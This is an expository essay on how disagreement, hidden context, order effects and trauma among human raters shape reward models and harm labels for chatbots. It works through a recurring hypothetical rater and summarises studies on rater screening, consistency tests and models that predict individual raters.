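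An outside anchor is an item whose harm the developer knows from a source other than the ratings, such as research on what happens to people who follow a piece of advice. One anchor sets the overall level, but correcting shifts that vary by content requires an anchor for each kind of content. Response B could have a harm of 40, with Ruth rating stalking items 20 points too high, or a harm of 60, with everyone else rating them 20 points too low. Anchors about insults or weapons would not help a developer decide which is true.

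### Hidden context and the Borda count

A reward model learns from pairwise choices, usually without any information about who made them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. Ruth's history and the item about a nerve agent that she read beforehand are both hidden context.

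A standard reward model fitted to pairwise comparisons of responses provably ranks them by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. This is the average share of comparisons a response wins against the other responses. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

Suppose 70% of raters have never been stalked and 30% have. The table shows how each group rates three responses on a scale where 100 is best.

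| Response | Never stalked | Stalked | Average opinion | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: save the messages, contact a support service | 70 | 80 | 73 | 65% |
| B: send one friendly reply | 75 | 5 | 54 | 70% |
| Curt refusal | 50 | 50 | 50 | 15% |

Response A beats B in 30% of comparisons and the refusal in all of them, for an average win rate of 65%. Response B wins 70% of its comparisons with A and 70% with the refusal, so the reward model ranks it first. Most raters find B slightly better than A, while the rest find it terrible, but a click doesn't record how strongly a rater prefers one response to another.

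The ranking also depends on which other responses are in the data. Suppose we add a second refusal that everyone finds slightly worse than the first. Response A beats the new refusal every time and B beats it 70% of the time, so A's count rises to 77% while B's stays at 70%. The reward model now ranks A above B, although no rater has changed their mind and 70% still prefer B. Raters who like B could also exploit the rule by pretending to prefer both refusals to A, which would lower A's count to 30%.

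Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the reward model ranks responses by average opinion if hidden context scatters the scores of all responses independently and in the same way. Ordinary noise can meet that condition, but a shift that affects only advice about stalkers does not. They also prove that no method can always recover the average ranking from comparisons alone. In the example, if raters who had been stalked scored A at 55 and B at 45, with the refusal still at 50, they would make the same choices as before, but B would now have the higher average, at 66 against 65.5.

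Averaging opinions gives more weight to people with extreme views. This helps if they know about a serious danger but does damage if they are mistaken or exaggerating, so the average isn't automatically the better guide.

### Scores with a spread

The proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, trains the reward model to give each response a range of possible scores instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that some hidden context affects how people judge the response. The developer can have people examine such responses, or use a cautious score from the bottom of the range.

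Siththaranjan and colleagues tested whether a reward model can reveal that its training data lacks information that affected the labels. They used Anthropic's early data, in which some workers chose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, and combined the two sets without telling the model which question each worker had answered. One version of the model gave each response a mean score and a spread, and another assigned probabilities to a set of fixed scores. In the first version, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data. The lower figure for the combined data signaled the missing information.

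They then gave the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, and counted how often each model scored the harmful response above the safe one.

| Reward model trained on the combined data | Prefers the harmful response | Matches workers' helpfulness choices |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
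| Mean and spread, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Only the cautious scores, taken from the lowest 1% of each range, improved on the standard model. They also lowered accuracy on helpfulness by about two points. The experiment tested reward models and did not train a chatbot with them.

The hidden context in this test was also unusually easy to detect, because each of the two questions accounted for half of the data. A history that affects a few raters on a few topics would be much harder to detect. If the model detected it, a score from the lowest 1% would give those raters something close to a veto. Ruth would have that veto over response B whether her harsh rating came from knowing how stalkers behave or from seeing her former partner's name in the prompt.

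## Evidence on selecting and screening raters

Developers can change who is in the rater pool. This can add knowledge that every current rater lacks, which no method of combining their ratings can do. Each rule for choosing raters removes some influences on the ratings and leaves others.

| Reason for keeping a rater | Mainly removes | Leaves in |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the developer | Carelessness and unusual thresholds | Mistakes the rater shares with the developer |
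| Agrees with their own earlier ratings | Noise | Any shift that stays the same from day to day |
| Has professional training | Errors from not knowing the subject | Differences in professional outlook |
| Belongs to the affected group | Errors from lack of experience | Differences in strictness, and distress common to the group |

### How OpenAI screened InstructGPT's raters

For InstructGPT, OpenAI wanted contractors who were good at spotting harmful outputs and sensitive to the preferences of different groups. Its researchers labeled a set of prompts and outputs, marking anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and measured how often applicants' labels matched their own. They compared rankings of outputs by quality in the same way. Both tests had a flexible cutoff of about 75% agreement. Applicants also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded, and named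 the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive content.

A screening test that scores applicants on agreement with the researchers' labels can select raters whose threshold for flagging harm is close to the researchers'. Suppose the test has 100 items, with severities spread evenly from 1 to 100, the researchers flag everything above 50, and the pass mark is 75%. An applicant who ranks the items perfectly but flags everything above 20 disagrees with the researchers on 30 items and fails. Another applicant uses the researchers' cutoff but carelessly gets every fifth item wrong, and passes with 80%. If the researchers' cutoff were 70, applicants who rank the items perfectly would pass with cutoffs from 45 to 95 instead of 25 to 75.

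The test is much less likely to screen out a rater whose labels shift only on a rare topic. If five of the 100 items concern stalking, Ruth's history can lower her agreement by at most five percentage points.

OpenAI's results don't show that screening made its raters more alike. The screened raters agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, while a second group from the same suppliers, who had not taken the screening test, agreed on 77.3%. The raters were choosing between outputs in general, so these figures reveal little about what either group considered harmful. They also wouldn't reveal a harm threshold that all the screened raters shared, because a shared threshold doesn't lower agreement.

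### Pressure to conform

A developer can also keep scoring raters on agreement after hiring them, which may change how they rate. The social network X did something similar in Community Notes, where volunteers write notes on misleading posts and rate how helpful others' notes are. From September 2022, volunteers gained points when their ratings matched a note's final status and lost points when they didn't, and newcomers needed a minimum score to write notes.

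Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, compared ratings from before and after the change using X's own model, which places raters and notes on a single scale that roughly reflects political viewpoint. The share of raters on the minority side of the scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained there moved closer to the center on average. Among 1,202 raters active in both periods, the correlation between how closely a rater's viewpoint matched a note's and the rating they gave it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell, by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

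The timing is consistent with raters starting to guess what the majority would think. But X relaxed its definition of a helpful note around the same time, and the new scoring applied to everyone, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The raters were also judging helpfulness, not harm.

Paid raters may have a stronger reason to conform than these volunteers, because their income depends on the client's approval. Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of crowdworkers had had work rejected or had not been paid for it. They also describe research in which workers handled unclear cases by trying to judge as the client would.

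Alimohammadi and colleagues model the effect as a weighted average:

reported rating = ρ × own judgment + (1 − ρ) × expected consensus

ρ is the weight raters give their own judgment. Under the model's assumptions, this weight falls as an item becomes more controversial. Suppose Ruth's own judgment of response B (the advice to send a former partner one friendly reply) is 59, but she expects the panel to settle on 40. With ρ at 0.5, she reports 49.5, just below the cutoff, so her label changes from harmful to safe. The panel's agreement improves, but the developer does not learn that Ruth disagreed.

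One proposed method weights raters by how predictable they are. It estimates each rater's leniency and viewpoint, then measures how far their actual ratings stray from what those estimates predict. A rater who disagrees with the majority in a predictable way keeps their influence. In tests on Community Notes data, this reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7%. The study did not show raters the new rule, so its effect on their behavior is unknown.

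The method might still reduce Ruth's weight, because X's model has only one scale for differences in viewpoint and would count her 20 extra points on an occasional item about stalking as unpredictability. A rater who copied the expected consensus would look very predictable.

### Self-consistency

Checking whether raters are consistent with themselves avoids using the developer's or the majority's judgment as the standard. Ghafouri and colleagues did this with the PLURIHARMS ratings of chatbot prompts. When the same person rated two similar prompts, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 35.7% of cases.

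That figure overstates the inconsistency. It comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers expected one prompt to get a higher rating. In one of these four pairs, one prompt asked how a school records grades and the other asked what personal details it keeps on its students. Of the 240 large differences, about 106 were in the direction the researchers expected, which suggests the raters were paying attention.

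The other three pairs are a better test because the researchers considered the two prompts in each pair equivalent. The two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. Some of these differences may still be reasonable, because the raters as a group also scored the reactor prompts differently, with averages of 79.6 and 64.7.

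### Does the consistency filter favor severe raters?

To decide which raters were inconsistent, Ghafouri and colleagues used another measure. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the rater's scores

A ratio well below 1 means the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme, while one near 1 means the theme makes no difference to how much the scores vary.

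Raters with low ratios, meaning the more consistent ones, were much stricter. A rater's inconsistency correlated at −0.65 with their average harm rating, and the more consistent half of the raters gave ratings 13.2 points higher than the other half. The filter may therefore reward severity. A rater who scores everything near 100 would be perfectly consistent in the ordinary sense.

The formula deals with this extreme case. If all of a rater's scores lie between 95 and 100 in no particular pattern, they vary as much within a theme as in random sets, so the ratio is about 1 and the rater counts as inconsistent. (If every score were exactly 100, the ratio would be zero divided by zero.)

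But the formula can still favor strict raters who use the whole scale. In a hypothetical set of 100 prompts, each theme has equal numbers of borderline and severe prompts, and the harmless prompts belong to no theme. Two raters each give 100 to every prompt above their own cutoff and 0 to every prompt below it.

| | Strict rater, cutoff 30 | Lenient rater, cutoff 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 harmless prompts, severity 10 | 0 | 0 |
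| 25 borderline prompts, severity 40 | 100 | 0 |
| 25 severe prompts, severity 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Variance within a theme | 0 | 2,500 |
| Variance of random sets | 2,500 | 1,875 |
| Inconsistency | 0 | 1.33 |

Each rater follows a fixed rule and would give exactly the same ratings again. But the filter would keep the strict rater and drop the lenient one, because the strict rater's scores within each theme are all at the top of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, which could explain part of the correlation of −0.65. How much it explains depends on the mix of prompts in the real themes.

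The effects of filtering also seem smaller than the published figures suggest. The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves of the pool, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the average rating by only about 6.6 points. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent raters changed the majority label on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent ones changed it on 11. The 17 prompts are 11% of the dataset's 150. The published figure is 18.6%, which is close to the percentage obtained by adding the two counts together.

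Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether raters' traits, including age, gender, politics, education and experience of online toxicity, predicted their inconsistency. None had a clear effect, so a developer can't use these traits to identify inconsistent raters. The result is also mildly reassuring for people like Ruth, since raters with more experience of toxicity were no less consistent than others.

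### Rating the same item twice

A more direct test is to show raters the same item again after they have had time to forget it. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had 22 people who spoke German and English label 96 texts as hateful or not, then label them again two to eight weeks later. Raters repeated their own earlier label 74.5% of the time, only about 10 points more often than two different raters agreed with each other (64.2%).

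If each person has a usual answer to each text and departs from it at random, 74.5% agreement between a person's two labels means they give their usual answer 85% of the time (0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745). Half of the texts changed language between rounds, but this did not make the labels less stable. The panel's majority label was the same in both rounds for 88.4% of texts, as expected if much of the inconsistency is noise.

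Individual raters repeated between 20.0% and 91.6% of their labels. The rater at 20.0% had passed every attention check. Guessing would give about 50%, so this person must have systematically reversed most labels, perhaps by misreading the question in one round.

*Consistency is Key* (2023) found almost the same stability in 16 people in the United States, who repeated 74.4% of their labels for offensive language after two weeks. They repeated 72.6% of their labels when judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task usually considered more objective. Unstable labels are therefore not limited to judgments of harm. However, researchers seldom check for them. The study found only 56 papers, out of more than 80,000 on computational linguistics, that reported how often raters agreed with themselves.

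Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, this adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. But twenty repeats can catch only very erratic raters, because someone who gives the same label 74.5% of the time in the long run could score anywhere from about 55% to 94% by chance.

All raters should repeat the same items, because a rater who happens to get difficult ones will look unreliable. Abercrombie and colleagues found that texts on which people disagreed with one another were often the ones on which they changed their own minds (a correlation of 0.62). Some of the repeated items should be plainly harmless, because someone who rates everything 100 passes any test that only checks whether repeated answers match.

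Even a good repeat test can detect only part of the difference between Ruth's rating and the panel's. It can detect the 2 points of noise, and also the 8 points from the nerve agent item if a different item comes first the second time. It would miss her 20 points for stalking because they would appear in both ratings, whether they came from knowledge or from distress.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

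Experts can correct errors that crowdworkers make on technical items, such as recipes for weapons, but they don't necessarily agree on what is harmful.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. They trained together for 90 minutes, then scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy and the likelihood of harm. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Researchers commonly treat values below 0.40 as poor agreement.

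The disagreement was smaller in points than these figures suggest. On average, a rating was about half a point from the panel's mean. The intraclass correlation falls when the responses are all of similar quality, because there is little real variation to detect. Responses about suicidal thoughts produced more disagreement than those about attention deficit disorder, but only by 0.14 points.

Raters agreed least on whether the chatbot made its limits clear. One psychiatrist scored 332 of the 360 responses a 2, while another averaged 3.8. In interviews, the first explained that a high score required the chatbot to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional. The second was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be giving therapy. Both had understood the question, so more training would have removed the difference only if one of them had given up a considered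 view.

The psychiatrists also had different priorities. One looked first for anything that could hurt the user. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make people close the chat and never ask for help again, and the third asked whether a reply suited the user's culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such ratings produces a standard that none of the experts holds. They suspect that longer training would mostly have taught the three to conform, and recommend that experts state their approach before rating.

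The interviews took place after the rating, so the psychiatrists may have been explaining their scores in hindsight. Nobody rated a response twice, which makes it impossible to tell how much of the disagreement was noise. The paper describes the harm scale in two opposite ways, so it isn't clear whether the psychiatrist with the highest harm scores saw the most danger or the least. With only three raters, all trained in the United States, the study can show that experts sometimes disagree but not how often.

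Pairwise comparisons would cancel some of the difference in strictness, but the first psychiatrist's rule would still give any response that said it came from an AI an advantage over one that didn't. As one of the three said, there is no objective test for a good response. Hiring more psychiatrists won't settle whether chatbots should say they are AI, so a developer has to decide.

### Recruiting people who have been harassed

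A developer could also look for raters with Ruth's experience, since people who have lived with a harm may recognize signs of it that others miss. Díaz and colleagues advise developers to consider raters' experience of gender-based harassment when they collect labels for it. They point out that women experience more sexual harassment online than men, and that among people who have experienced online abuse, women are more likely to call it abuse.

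Gender is a poor substitute for having been stalked. If 16% of women have been stalked, most members of an all-female panel will not have that experience. Díaz and colleagues point out that relevant experience doesn't always follow demographic lines, and cite a study in which feminist and antiracist activists' labels improved hate speech models. Selecting by group can also be illegal. OpenAI said it could not hire contractors on demographic criteria, so it asked applicants which groups' sensitive content they felt able to judge, though their answers reflect confidence as much as knowledge.

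Asking applicants directly whether they have been stalked would find more people who have, but some applicants might lie to get the work. Suppose 110 of 1,000 applicants have been stalked and say so, and 5% of the other 890 falsely say the same. About 45 of the 155 people who qualify, or 29%, would then never have been stalked. Checking their claims would require details or documents, and asking for those is far more intrusive than the original question.

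Even an honest answer carries risks for the rater. A developer can learn from the answer only by linking it to that person's ratings, and in a small workforce a few such facts can identify someone. Crowdworkers also have little power to refuse. Díaz and colleagues report that clients can reject work without paying and block workers who complain. Someone who needs the job may disclose a trauma they would rather keep private, and they have no control over who later sees it.

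The work could harm these raters further, because they would get the material closest to their own trauma. According to Díaz and colleagues, workers often can't tell beforehand that a job contains disturbing content, and nondisclosure agreements can stop them from talking about it afterward, even to get support.

Ethical safeguards, however, often exclude people whom the material has hurt before. Volunteers for *Consistency is Key*, for example, had to declare that offensive language would not affect them badly. Such a rule protects people, but it can lower a panel's harm ratings, just as letting raters skip upsetting items can.

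A developer could reduce these problems by asking which topics applicants know well and are willing to rate, without asking how they know them. Ruth could choose stalking without saying she had been stalked, since someone who works with victims might choose it too. An outside organization could hold any further details and give the developer only a code for each group of raters. Raters should also be able to skip items or leave a topic without losing pay.

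The developer would then have to treat these raters differently from the others. If it kept scoring Ruth on agreement with a panel whose members had never dealt with a stalker, she would have a financial reason to stop reporting what the developer had recruited her to notice.

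## Benchmarks of models that predict individual raters

An individual-rater model predicts how each rater would label an item, including items the rater never saw. A developer can then combine the predictions, use only some of them, or fit the chatbot to one person. For example, a developer who recruits a rater for what she knows about stalking can use her predicted ratings without averaging them with everyone else's. Researchers test these models by holding back some of each person's ratings and measuring how well the model predicts them.

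### One shared model with an output per rater

Later work often starts from a design by Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*. The language model BERT turns a post into 768 numbers, and a small output layer for each rater turns those numbers into that person's predicted label. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of such models, gives the quantity that training minimizes:

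total error = sum, over every recorded label, of the error in predicting that rater's label for that item

Every label trains the shared part of the model, so posts that Ruth never labeled still help the model predict her labels, even though they don't affect her output layer.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested the design on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen people had labeled the posts for hate speech, about three per post. The model predicted all 18 people's labels for each post and took the majority.

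| Model | Hateful posts caught | Flags that were correct | F1 (combines both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 68.8% | 49.5% | 57.3 |
| Separate model for each rater | 46.1% | 64.0% | 53.5 |
| Shared model, one output per rater | 60.0% | 59.0% | 59.5 |

The separate models did worst because each was trained on only one person's labels. The shared model had the best F1, but part of its lead comes from a change of threshold. For every 100 hateful posts, it raised about 29 fewer false alarms than the model trained on majority labels but missed 9 more hateful posts. The model trained on majority labels is therefore better if a miss is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm.

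Predicted votes also show which posts will divide people. But a model trained to predict disagreement directly did this about as well, so a developer who only wants to find divisive items doesn't need to model individual raters.

The shared model performed poorly when raters had supplied few labels. On a second dataset, in which 82 people labeled emotions in Reddit comments, it beat the majority-label model on only two of six emotions. Fear made up 1.6% of labels, so a rater with 100 labels would have marked it once or twice. After the researchers dropped the 29 people with the fewest labels, the shared model led on four of the six emotions, by small margins. Developers can't drop raters this way if one of them is the only person who knows about a particular harm, such as stalking.

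### Choosing whose predicted votes count

The majority of predicted votes has the same weakness as any majority, since Ruth's vote is still one of many. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer decide whose votes count by giving seats on a jury to people with chosen characteristics. The system draws raters from the dataset who fit those seats, predicts how each would rate the item and averages the predictions. It repeats this process many times and reports the median of the averages, so an unusual draw has little influence.

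Suppose the model predicts that people who have been stalked would rate the harm of response B (advice to send a former partner one friendly reply) at 64, and that other people would rate it at 40. If people who have been stalked hold 3 of the jury's 12 seats, the jury's rating is 46, below the cutoff of 50. If they hold 6 seats, the rating is 52 and the label changes to harmful. The method also needs data on which raters have been stalked, which harmlessness datasets rarely contain.

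In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) predict how members of the group that a text targets would rate it. Because the text determines whose ratings to use, the developer has less discretion, but the method doesn't help with response B, which targets no group.

### Clusters of raters and a vector for each person

A model can also represent each rater as a vector, a short list of numbers that it learns from the person's labels. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes this as one of the standard designs. A rater-severity model instead gives each person a single number for strictness.

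In a reward model, the vector could work like this:

score for this rater = score for everyone + (rater's vector · response's vector)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose the first entry of a response's vector measures whether it advises contact with a stalker, and the second whether it is curt. Response B has a general score of 0.5 and the vector (1, 0), while a curt refusal has a general score of 0 and the vector (0, 1). For a rater with the vector (0, 0), the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 62% chance of preferring response B. If Ruth's vector is (−1.5, −0.2), her scores are −1.0 for response B and −0.2 for the refusal, and her chance of preferring B falls to 31%. In a real model the entries have no names, and the model's input doesn't identify Ruth's concern as stalking.

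The vector gives the model the rater's identity as an input, so that identity is no longer hidden context. A rater's overall strictness affects both options in a pairwise choice equally and cancels out, so the vector can capture only shifts that depend on the content.

A recent alternative groups raters who tend to agree and trains one output per group. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that this beat both majority labels and one model per rater, with less computation. Pooling gives each output more labels to learn from, but it could also erase Ruth's 20 points, because people who agree with her about insults and weapons may know nothing about stalkers.

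### Personalized predictions of chatbot harm

Li and colleagues tested personalization on the PLURIHARMS ratings. For each of the 100 raters, a model learned from ratings of 100 prompts and then predicted the person's ratings of the other 50. They compared this with models that learned from the average rating of each prompt. The table shows the average error on the 100-point scale.

| Model and method | Fitted to average ratings | Fitted to each person |
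|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, with the ratings in its prompt | 25.4 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5, with the ratings in its prompt | 25.6 | 19.5 |
| GPT-4.1, with a written summary of values | 26.0 | 23.3 |
| SafetyAnalyst, a specialized safety model | 36.1 | 31.1 |

Random guessing had an error of 38.6 points, and GPT-4.1 without any ratings had an error of 26.3 points. Giving GPT-4.1 the average ratings helped very little, while giving it the person's own ratings cut its error by about a quarter. The summaries GPT-4.1 wrote from a person's ratings were less useful than the ratings themselves, so a description such as "cares about privacy" seems to leave out much of what makes a person's ratings distinctive. GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4.1.

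An error of almost 20 points is still large. Some of it is unavoidable because the same raters often gave quite different scores to equivalent prompts. The improvement of 5.8 points may come largely from learning how strictly each person uses the scale. Researchers could test this by adding each rater's usual difference from the average to the predictions based on average ratings, then measuring how much of the 5.8-point improvement from personalization remained.

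### What an 86% gain in accuracy means

Kumar and colleagues used a simpler kind of personalization. The Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier, gives each comment a score from 0 to 1, and a filter hides comments that score above a threshold. They looked for the threshold that best matched people's answers about whether they personally wanted to see each comment. The best single threshold for everyone had an accuracy of 0.37, compared with an average of 0.68 when each participant had a separate threshold.

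The published 86% increase in accuracy is relative to 0.37; the absolute increase is 31 percentage points. The 22% increase for demographic groups is also relative to 0.37, but the largest increase in the detailed results is 20.6%, for age, where accuracy reached 0.44. Separate thresholds by politics or LGBTQ+ identity did not improve accuracy, and separate thresholds by race lowered it slightly.

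The baseline makes the gain from personal thresholds look larger than it is. The researchers chose thresholds by F1, which can favor a filter that hides almost everything. We can work out from the single threshold's published precision and accuracy that people wanted to hide only about 35% of the comments. A filter that hid nothing would therefore have been right about 65% of the time, only three percentage points less than the personal thresholds.

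Even that small lead may not carry over to new comments. Kumar and colleagues do not describe testing the fitted thresholds on held-out comments, and each participant had rated only 20. For participants who wanted nothing hidden, the researchers set the threshold to the maximum, which fits their 20 answers almost by definition.

A personal threshold can also correct only a threshold shift, because Perspective ranks the comments in the same order for everybody. Ruth can have a stricter filter, but not one that is stricter about stalking in particular. The improvement in the PLURIHARMS test is better evidence for personalization because it was measured on prompts for which the models had not seen the person's ratings.

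### Why demographic information adds little

Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that knowing a rater's group helps predict their labels much less than knowing who the rater is. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly by training the language model Llama 3 8B to predict individual raters' labels in five datasets, including the chatbot conversations from DICES. Some versions of the model received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number for the rater, or both.

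On new texts labeled by familiar raters, demographic information improved predictions a little, and the rater's ID number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID made no substantial difference. On texts labeled by unfamiliar raters, none of this information helped noticeably.

Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographics improved predictions mainly for raters with a unique combination of traits. When a dataset has only one Black woman from Generation X or older with a high school education, that description identifies her just as an ID number would. Predictions for raters with common combinations did not consistently improve. Demographics also didn't help with unfamiliar raters, as they should have if the model had learned from them how groups differ.

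The small gaps between groups help explain this. If the two groups compared were equally large, Homan and colleagues' estimates for DICES imply that whether a rater is Black or White would account for about 0.5% of the variation in strictness. Age would account for roughly 9%, so it might have helped somewhat. The DICES test on unfamiliar raters included only 25 people, so it could have missed a small benefit.

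A smaller run with Mistral 7B on two of the five datasets repeated the main pattern. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* had also found in 2023 that demographics add nothing once a model has the rater's ID. Fleisig and colleagues, however, found that demographics helped, while ID numbers made predictions worse than those from the text alone. Each person in their data, which came from Kumar and colleagues, rated 20 comments, whereas raters in the five datasets averaged between about 41 and 350 labels. An ID number may be useless until the model has been trained on enough of that person's labels.

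Asking a model to imitate a group is no substitute for training it on that group's ratings. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 language models could predict the distribution of people's answers to survey and experimental questions. The best model scored 40.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than assuming that every answer is equally common and 100 is perfect. The models had particular trouble with specific demographic groups, especially religious and ideological ones. Scores rose with model size, so newer models may do better. But training models to follow instructions made them worse at questions on which people disagree, which are the ones where a developer would most want predictions.

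### Dissenting raters and new users

Models that predict individual raters are least accurate for the raters who disagree most with others, the people these models were supposed to represent. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 algorithms on 46 datasets of ratings, including several on hate speech. When a rater's disagreement with others was one standard deviation above average, the squared prediction error was higher by 0.025 of the squared range of the scale. On a 100-point scale, if a model's typical error for an average rater is 20 points, its error for the dissenting rater would be about 25.5 points.

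One possible reason is that models treat an unusual rating partly as noise. A standard rule for estimating a person's shift from a few ratings is

estimated shift = observed shift × τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

where τ is the standard deviation of true shifts across raters, σ is that of the noise in one rating, and n is the number of ratings. Suppose τ is 10 points and σ is 20, and Ruth's ratings of stalking items average exactly 20 points above the panel's.

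| Ruth's ratings of stalking items | Estimated shift |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 points |
| 5 | 11 points |
| 20 | 17 points |
| 100 | 19 points |

The rule gives the smallest average error across raters, but it makes an unusual person look more ordinary than they are. It also implies that raters who supply more labels should be easier to predict, but Lowmanstone and colleagues found no significant evidence of this. Some dissenters may be careless, and no algorithm can predict random answers, however many it sees. The study can't distinguish careless raters from those who disagree for consistent reasons. However, *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) reports that sparse labels have made predictions for particular raters vary widely, although models of individual raters do about as well as majority-vote models and sometimes better.

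The results for unfamiliar raters suggest that when a new chatbot user has supplied no labels, asking about age or gender won't help much to predict their ratings, so the developer should ask for a few ratings instead. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) studied Reddit users' verdicts on other people's behavior. Five of a person's earlier comments on similar situations predicted their verdict better than anything they had disclosed about themselves, and better than many or all of their posts. Earlier research described in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* found that even a few labels help if they concern highly controversial texts.

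A developer would therefore learn more about Ruth's view of response B from five ratings of messages from former partners than from a hundred ratings of weapons questions. But the developer has to know which topic to ask about, and a user may not want to rate messages like the ones that frightened them.

### Predicting a rating without its distortion

A model that perfectly predicted an individual rater's labels would also reproduce that rater's distortions. If Ruth always rates the nerve agent item before relationship advice, and this order lowers her rating of the advice by 8 points, the model learns to predict the lower rating. Benchmarks count such predictions as accurate because they compare them with the ratings people actually gave.

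For item order, a developer could correct the prediction. The model would take the previous item as an extra input during training:

predicted rating = f(item, rater, previous item)

To label a new item, the developer would run the model with many different previous items and average the results. If the model predicted, leaving out noise, that Ruth would rate response B at 57 after the nerve agent item and at 65 on average across all previous items, the developer would use 65. The developer could correct for position in the queue in the same way. For the fortieth tweet in Beck and colleagues' data, the correction would add 2.2 percentage points to the chance of a "hate speech" label.

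This method works because the developer can randomize the order, so chance determines whether Ruth rates an item about relationships after a shocking item or a mild one. Kumar and colleagues showed each batch of 20 comments in random order, which would suit this method if the order differed between raters and the data include it. Choosing a neutral value is also fairly uncontroversial. However, averaging over all previous items doesn't remove the effect of the whole pool, so a mostly mild pool would still make borderline items look worse.

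Neither step is possible with trauma. A developer could add "has been stalked" as an input and set it to "no" for Ruth, but the data don't include the ratings she would have given if nobody had stalked her. The model would have to rely on ratings from people who have not been stalked but resemble her in other recorded ways. They may differ from her in unrecorded ways, such as how readily they see hostility.

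Even a perfect estimate of how Ruth would have rated without the stalking might be the wrong one to use. If 15 of her 20 points come from knowing how stalkers behave and 5 from distress, setting the input to "no" removes all 20, including the 15 that come from knowledge.

| Influence | Can the data show the same rater with and without it? | Is there an agreed neutral value? |
|---|---|---|
| Previous item | Yes, with random order | Nearly |
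| Screen design | Yes, if raters switch between designs | No, since no design is known to be correct |
| Months of exposure | Partly, mixed with practice and changes in the news | No, since both novices and veterans can be wrong |
| Earlier trauma | No | No |

A more promising approach is to change the item rather than the rater's history. If Ruth reacts to her former partner's name, the developer can replace the name in the prompt and predict her rating of the new version. Suppose the prediction falls from 65 to 60. The developer can drop those 5 points, because Ruth probably wouldn't defend the name as a reason for her rating, and keep the 15 that remain when only the facts are left. The model needs enough of Ruth's own ratings with and without the name to learn its effect, because the name means nothing to other raters. The developer also has to suspect that the name affects her ratings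 before testing for it.

### When one answer must serve everyone

A developer who can accurately predict each person's rating still has to decide whose rating to follow. Following the user's own rating can fail the users who most need help. For example, someone whose former partner has just started sending messages may have no experience of stalking and may rate response B as harmless. A chatbot fitted to that person's ratings would recommend the friendly reply. Ruth's rating would serve the user better, though the user has no reason to agree with it yet.

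Personalization fails more clearly when content can harm people other than the user. Someone planning an attack might rate bomb-making instructions as harmless, but the developer should not relax the threshold for that user. Personal ratings make most sense for content that mainly affects the reader, such as crude jokes or violence in fiction.

For everything else the developer needs a policy on disagreement. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three aims for such a policy. A chatbot can cover the range of views that people hold, follow one specified view faithfully, or give each answer as often as people in some population would. The third aim makes sense for simulating a survey but is a strange way to give safety advice. If 70% of people favored the friendly reply, the chatbot would recommend it in 70% of conversations, whatever the other 30% knew about its dangers. The chatbot can cover the range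 of views when it can explain that some people would reply once and why others consider that risky, but not when it must either give instructions or refuse.

A reward model with one score per response can also represent only one view. Jury learning at least lets the developer check how much each label depends on the choice of jury. In the example with predicted ratings of 64 and 40, response B is labeled safe if people who have been stalked hold fewer than 5 of the 12 seats and harmful if they hold more than 5. With exactly 5, its score is on the cutoff. An item with predicted ratings of 90 and 85 is labeled harmful with any jury. A developer could recalculate each label with several plausible juries, accept the labels that never change, and have people discuss the rest before training on them.
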